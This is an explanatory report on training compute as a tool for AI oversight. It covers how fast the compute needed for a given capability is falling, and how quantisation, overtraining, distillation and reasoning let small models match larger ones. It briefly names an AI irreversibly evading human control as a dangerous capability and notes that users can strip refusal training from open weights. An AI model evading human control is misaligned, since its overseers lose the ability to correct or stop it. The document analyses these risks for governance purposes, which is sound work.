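# Cheaper AI for everyone and the control of dangerous capabilities

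## What is training compute, and why do governments use it to oversee AI?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the chips that supply it are expensive and come from very few manufacturers. Governments have therefore used training compute to identify models that may need oversight. However, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, which makes useful AI available to people and countries with little money but also makes harmful abilities available to more people.

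### Training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets these weights automatically. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. After trillions of tokens, the weights store what the model has learned. Engineers use "parameters" to mean almost the same thing as "weights".

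The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, splits training into two stages. Pre-training, the stage just described, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers. Post-training has usually needed much less compute, though recent gains in ability have depended on it more. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

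Inference is the computation a trained model does each time someone uses it. The model's weights stay fixed. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular services produce enormous numbers of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Newer "reasoning" models use even more inference compute because they write out long intermediate steps before answering.

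### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single multiplication or addition. (A chip's speed, confusingly, has almost the same name. It is the number of such operations per second.) Developers rarely count operations one by one. They use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, shows where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter, and this "forward pass" is all that inference requires. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. This involves two sets of slopes, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values between layers,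 and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter, bringing the total to 6. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the same split.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) put AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at about 10^20 FLOP and GPT-3, from the same year as AlphaFold, at roughly a thousand times that. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP.

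Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. In its guidelines for companies that must estimate their training compute, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they actually reach. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. If it averages half of that, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 million chip-hours. That would take one chip 400 years and a cluster of 10,000 chips about 15 days.

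Inference on the same model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. The developer would have to serve 45 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training did. A few hundred questions from one person use a tiny fraction of that compute, but a service that handled half a billion requests a day would match it in three months.

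The rule of thumb ignores attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, with totals 12% higher than the rule's for the smallest version and 20% higher for the 70-billion-parameter version. On that basis, the worked example comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is tolerable, since the Commission accepts an error margin of 30%.

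The rule needs more adjustment for newer training methods. Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, so the calculation should include only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based form of post-training, needs a separate calculation because the model must generate the text that it then learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate that text, another for a reference model to score it, and then an ordinary training step. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

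A figure for training compute also depends partly on conventions about what to count. The Commission asks developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The total excludes safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge.

### Weights, and three kinds of access

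This arithmetic produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the file for the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published that file for anyone to download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a service. Some companies offer a middle option, letting customers fine-tune a closed model (train it a little further for a particular purpose) without giving them the weights. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which normally implies that the training code and data are public as well.

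The choice between closed and open weights affects safety because it determines which safeguards a developer can use. A closed-model provider can filter requests, watch for abuse, fix a flaw for every user at once and cut off a customer. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still do so after release, but users can remove that training, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies real benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine the model properly, small teams can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

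People who argue about "access to AI" often mean different things by it, and it helps to keep three of them apart:

- Training a model from scratch takes a large cluster, skilled engineers and, at the frontier (the most capable models of the day), hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Running a model takes the weights and far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest perhaps a few dozen for one copy of a frontier model. The 140-gigabyte file above would fit in the memory of two 80-gigabyte chips, which a user can rent by the hour.
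- Calling a model over the internet takes a connection and, usually, a fee per token. The provider owns or rents the chips, sets the conditions and can withdraw the service.

A hospital in a country with no large data centre will almost certainly never train a large model, but it may be able to fine-tune or run an existing one. Controls on computing power also affect these activities very unequally. They can stop someone who needs thousands of chips to train a model, but they barely affect someone who has downloaded a model and needs two chips to fine-tune or run it.

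### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is one that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, or that could let a model escape human control. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automating cyberattacks, helping to design biological weapons, producing targeted disinformation and irreversibly evading human control. The term does not usually cover biased or abusive output, although such output is a real harm.

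The label "dangerous" refers to what a model can do, and the same ability often has a good use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That list could help a defender repair the software or an attacker break into it. The evidence that an ability is dangerous also tends to be weaker than the word suggests. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, which is weaker than showing that they would.

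By contrast, *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as these models improve, so a model that met it two years ago may no longer do so, even though it can still help with the same harms.

A model can also be dangerous without much training compute. AlphaFold was trained with 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a chatbot requires, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could assist weapons development. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and the case for monitoring compute depends on that expectation.

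### Why compute attracted regulators

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, set out that case at length, starting with why compute matters. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that as parameters, data and compute grow together, a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Developers have acted on this, and the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. The curve can't be used to predict when a model will gain a particular skill, so compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. But a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

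The second half of the case is practical, and here the authors point to four properties.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced one with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, some facilities could be underground, and inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are computing.

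Governments can also withhold chips, because chips are physical objects and only one user can use a given chip at a time. Ideas are much harder to hold back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Third, compute use can be measured. Chips have known speeds and running times, so an owner can calculate how much computing a cluster can do or a training run used. A research team's talent has no comparable unit.

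Finally, few firms make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. These figures are from the early 2020s. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which such concentration makes hardware controls workable is getting shorter.

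Sastry and colleagues also rated the alternatives on the same properties. The ratings are the authors' judgements and not measurements.

| | Detectable | Can be withheld | Can be counted | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
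| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row shows why the paper calls for oversight to begin before a model exists. Most product regulation deals with sale and use, but a copy of a trained model can run on modest hardware almost anywhere, and thieves may steal even weights the developer never meant to release. The "medium" rating for the ability to withhold a trained model seems too high once its weights are public. The paper compares compute to the chemical precursors and nuclear materials that governments already track because it would be too late to act once a weapon was finished.

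Governments have acted on parts of this reasoning. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report very large training runs. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models are subject to extra requirements. Ansari objects that these reporting rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

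A fall in the compute needed for a given ability helps most people who want to use AI. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes that start-ups, researchers and smaller governments can get advanced capabilities from downloadable models while saving heavily on compute. But dangerous capabilities also come to need less compute. Pilz and colleagues expect a few big spenders to reach them first and a growing number of others to follow, perhaps soon after. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Each fall in the compute required also weakens the main tool governments have for noticing dangerous models, because such a model can come from a smaller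 cluster and a training run that no one thought large enough to report.

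## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold every year, but nobody knows the exact rate. Central estimates for recent language models range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the lowest of these rates and less than two at the highest.

### Holding ability fixed

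To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of ability, such as a score on a test, and find the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it at each date. Suppose that this minimum falls by the same factor, g, every year. Then

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed at the start and C(t) is the compute needed t years later. A tenfold fall takes 1 / log10(g) years. The table shows what different values of g would do for the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, which takes about 3.5 million hours of H100 time to train.

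| Annual factor g | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Chip-hours needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 390,000 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 97,000 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 0.8 years | 14,000 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 years | 970 |

If g is 3, a single chip would still take 44 years after two years of progress, so a developer would need a sizeable cluster. If g is 60, eight chips would finish the job in five days. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the same range of 3 to 60. It warns that oversight based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

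The formula assumes that g is constant across years, levels of ability and sizes of training run, and each of these assumptions may not hold. C(t) can also leave out some of the compute used to reach a capability. For example, when a developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's training run.

### The record up to 2023

The early estimates come from image recognition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that compute had fallen by a factor of 44, which works out at a factor of 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later found a faster fall for the same kind of task, with the compute needed halving every nine months, or falling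 by a factor of 2.5 a year, though their 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from four to 25 months.

The standard reference for language models is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to the summary in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to annual factors of 1.8 to 6.3, in line with the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

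Ho's group used 231 published results from many laboratories, rather than controlled experiments, and fitted an equation relating each model's performance to its size, its training data and its date. Compute and methods improved together, so the data can't easily show which of them made a model better. The equation also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year, which was plainly untrue. A member of Ho's group acknowledges this problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Correcting for it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower, or it could make it faster. With updated data, the interval for the annual factor widens to between 1.5 and 64.

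### Newer models, higher numbers

Such estimates are hard to extend past 2023 because benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, stop distinguishing between models once most score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, rising as the model's capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. Results from models that took several of the tests link the easy tests to the hard ones. On this scale, GPT-4 as released in March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

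Their next step was to separate compute from method with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from scaling up, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models built to the same recipe at different sizes, and only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

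That answer depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The first two generations imply that the compute needed falls by factors of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The same calculation also gives the performance effect, which is what a developer gains by using the same amount of compute as last year with newer methods. This is about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the 0.55 points by which the best models were improving.

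Aaron Scher used a simpler method and got much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risk from AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of about a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low for compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 per year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

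Two models from Alibaba show how the compute needed can fall that fast. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and beat it on most tests, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and the extra tokens add to the compute needed to run it, which offsets part of the saving in training.

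### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the gap arises because the researchers measured different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, whereas Scher's benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which has become very important. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models predicted text equally well. Their benchmark results still improved about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. A measure of pre-training alone would have missed all of that improvement. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has a reliable rate for post-training alone.

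The choice of models matters as much. Scher measured catch-up, the speed at which others can repeat something already achieved. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because the training compute for such a model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will go on using existing models to build new ones. An estimate of how soon a dangerous capability will spread should include the help followers get, though distillation is possible only after someone has trained the teacher.

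The data are also uncertain, because developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. Each trend line is based on only a few models, so errors in the estimates can produce absurdly steep slopes. At one of Scher's score levels, the compute needed appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 244 million.

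Grok 4 suggests a more general objection. If a developer uses a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, the next model to match that model's performance will look very efficient. One critic argued that Scher's whole result depended on two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that the average had changed a lot for the removal of two models. The median therefore seems more robust than the headline figure of 60. Both numbers may still be too high, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions. The critic's own forecast for the same measure was a 13-fold fall over the next year, not far from Scher's 20.

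Other recent estimates are both higher and lower than these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 4 a year, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Epoch AI essay, from February 2026, estimates a factor of about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got only 2.5, but he was estimating a different quantity. Half the weight in his average goes to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test, which has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

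Some evidence suggests that progress sped up in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. This gives some reason to doubt that the 2012–2023 average still holds, but it does not show that g is seven times larger. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and the record covers only one company's models on a test set drawn from its own code.

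### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates so far give one rate for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether that is right by running experiments instead of collecting published results. They trained very small language models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the changes together, including the switch to a modern architecture, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they could not test, the total stayed under 100, compared with about 22,000 implied by the 2024 study.

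Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. The larger was replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, with the Transformer, which relates tokens to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023, around 10^22 FLOP for a typical notable model, gives a factor of 352 for the early Transformer. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which saved another factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the other improvements counted added a factor of just 2.6.

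Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 per year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 over the same period, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of steadily improving chips would provide.

The extrapolation is the weak point. As Epoch AI notes, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold across another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and everything after 2023, and they ran no experiments on data, which could matter a great deal. The Epoch AI essay observes that models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

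A separate check at small scale supports the slower rate. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) examines a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Entrants document every record, so the compute figures are unusually good. From the original GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year with the data held fixed, and about 2.2 a year with a rough allowance for better data. Some of the winning techniques work only at that size, so even these rates may slightly overstate how fast compute needs are falling for small developers.

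Scale-dependence also makes any single value of g depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The training runs get bigger over the series, but they use no new inventions. The models' efficiency advantage grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

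Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how much differences in training scale can distort a measurement of efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain looks like 3.3 times. But if the company used the 2026 methods with the old budget of 10^25, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain would be 2.5 times. The difference is modest because only a year separates the two models. Over a decade in which budgets grew by many orders of magnitude, the distortion can be far larger. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons between recent models when judging how fast the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall.

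### What this means for access

The headline rates overstate progress for a university group or start-up that trains its own models on a small budget, because much of that progress was never available at such a small scale. Such a group may also struggle to spot the next important method, since a method that greatly improves a large training run can show little benefit in a small one. Better data is a partial exception. In Gundlach's rough comparison, newer datasets cut the training text needed to match the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of about 10, compared with 3 to 4 for the largest, although the original small model had also been trained less efficiently.

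Well-funded followers, by contrast, still work at a scale where the large gains apply, for example when trying to match a 10^25 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute. But they can't count on repeating the gains of 2012 to 2023, because the leading model is already a Transformer with sensible proportions, and C0 already includes those savings. Further falls in compute have to come from new methods, better data, post-training and learning from the leader's outputs. Scher's catch-up figures include all of these, so his median of 16, though noisy, is more relevant to the spread of a new capability than the older figure of 3.

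The access effect therefore reaches developers unevenly. Companies and governments that can afford large clusters benefit first and fully from the falling cost of training. People with a few chips benefit mainly when one of those developers releases a model they can download, adapt and run.

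## How do small models come to match older large ones?

Developers now train small models on far more text, teach them with the outputs of larger models, and let them work through a problem at length before answering. On standard tests, a model that fits on a gaming PC can now match one that needed a data centre a year or so earlier. In Epoch AI's data, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. Google's Gemma 2, released a year later with 27 billion parameters, did slightly better on hard science questions and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

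### What fits in memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a chip or group of chips has to hold all the model's weights in memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. Most developers publish weights at 16 bits, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, more than the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each, which spreads the 16 values over that block's range. A 4-bit model has as many parameters as the original but takes about a quarter of the memory. It usually runs faster too, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights. Quantisation loses some accuracy, typically very little at 8 bits, more at 4 and a lot below that, though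 the loss varies with the model and the task. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) lists quantisation among the reasons that capable models now run on consumer devices, but does not measure the loss of accuracy.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

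An open-weight model can therefore be far too large to run on a laptop. Anyone can download Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But at 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s, or seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing.

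A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but does little to reduce memory use. The developer splits parts of the network into many "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it needs roughly a tenth of the computation of an ordinary model its size. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token.

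The mixture-of-experts model is somewhat less capable than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released on the same day. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the ordinary model scored 67%. Someone with one slow chip and enough memory may still prefer the mixture-of-experts model because it answers several times faster.

### Training a small model for longer

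The loss of a language model, its error in predicting text, roughly follows the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. Researchers fit the constants to the results of many training runs. Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a developer has to trade size against data. The best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule after the DeepMind model that made it famous.

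That rule gives the lowest loss for the training budget but doesn't account for what the model will cost to run. A company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on much more text, a practice engineers call overtraining. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports roughly 1,900.

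A small model can take a lot of compute to train. By the usual rule of thumb, the Llama 3 run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with about 78 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. That model would probably have been better, but it would have needed ten times the memory and compute for every token it generated. In effect, Meta spent more on training so that its users would spend less each time they ran the model.

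More data can't make up for small size indefinitely, because extra tokens shrink only the last term of the equation and leave A/N^α unchanged. Overtrained models are also harder to fine-tune, according to earlier work cited in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

### Distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to make a good small model. In its strict form, a large "teacher" model gives a probability for every token that could come next, and a small "student" model learns to match all of those probabilities. Ordinary training shows the student only the token that actually followed. The teacher's probabilities contain more information, such as which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

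In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student until the compute budget reaches a certain level, which is higher for larger students, and ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it does better to spend the compute on the student directly. Distillation therefore saves compute mainly for those who can use an existing model as the teacher.

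They also found that as the teacher model improves, its predictions become harder for a small student model to imitate, and past some point the student's results get worse.

Outsiders can rarely distil a closed model in the strict sense, because the provider doesn't reveal the full list of probabilities. Instead, they train on the model's written answers as they would on ordinary text, which most people now also call distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics.

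| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

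The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on the two harder tests. The smallest student scores little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing.

The training takes little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For the 7-billion-parameter student, that requires 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about four days on a single H100 running at half its peak speed. This excludes the compute needed to generate the text and to train R1 and Qwen2.5, which others had already trained.

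Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs across a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. According to the essay, it would be surprising if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than their larger versions when a task depends on recalling many facts.

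### The dispute over Chinese models

How much distillation contributes has become a diplomatic question. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they say these companies broke the providers' terms of use and distilled on such a scale that it became the core of how they develop models.

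China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless the next day. It said that distillation is common practice and that American firms distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the full Chinese text, in Qianlong's *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026), the ministry also said that the technique helps developing countries, and objected to the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements.

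The ministry is right that the practice runs in both directions. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to post-train its model Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Thinking Machines had a lawful way to learn from an open Chinese model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. Breaking those terms is not the same as breaking the law. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, states that distillation is not illegal.

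It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

The best public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of these exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote that he thought this would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had far more data, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert judged that this much could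 meaningfully improve a model, because Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training.

Lambert still doubts that distillation is decisive, because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by another AI researcher, similarly argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

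Some details of the US advisory also look doubtful. Its list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a lot of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely. The advisory makes a reasonable case that the companies collected data on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how much this improved their models. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is more consistent with distillation being one important factor than with it being the main reason.

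### Reasoning instead of size

A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning at greater length before it answers. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 15-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses the same compute as a 150-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. Longer reasoning particularly suits people with little hardware, who can wait for an answer but may not be able to buy more memory.

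In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's original Phi 4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond. Less than five months later, a reasoning version with the same number of parameters scored 68.9%. Microsoft had also trained the reasoning version further, so longer answers don't explain the whole difference. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

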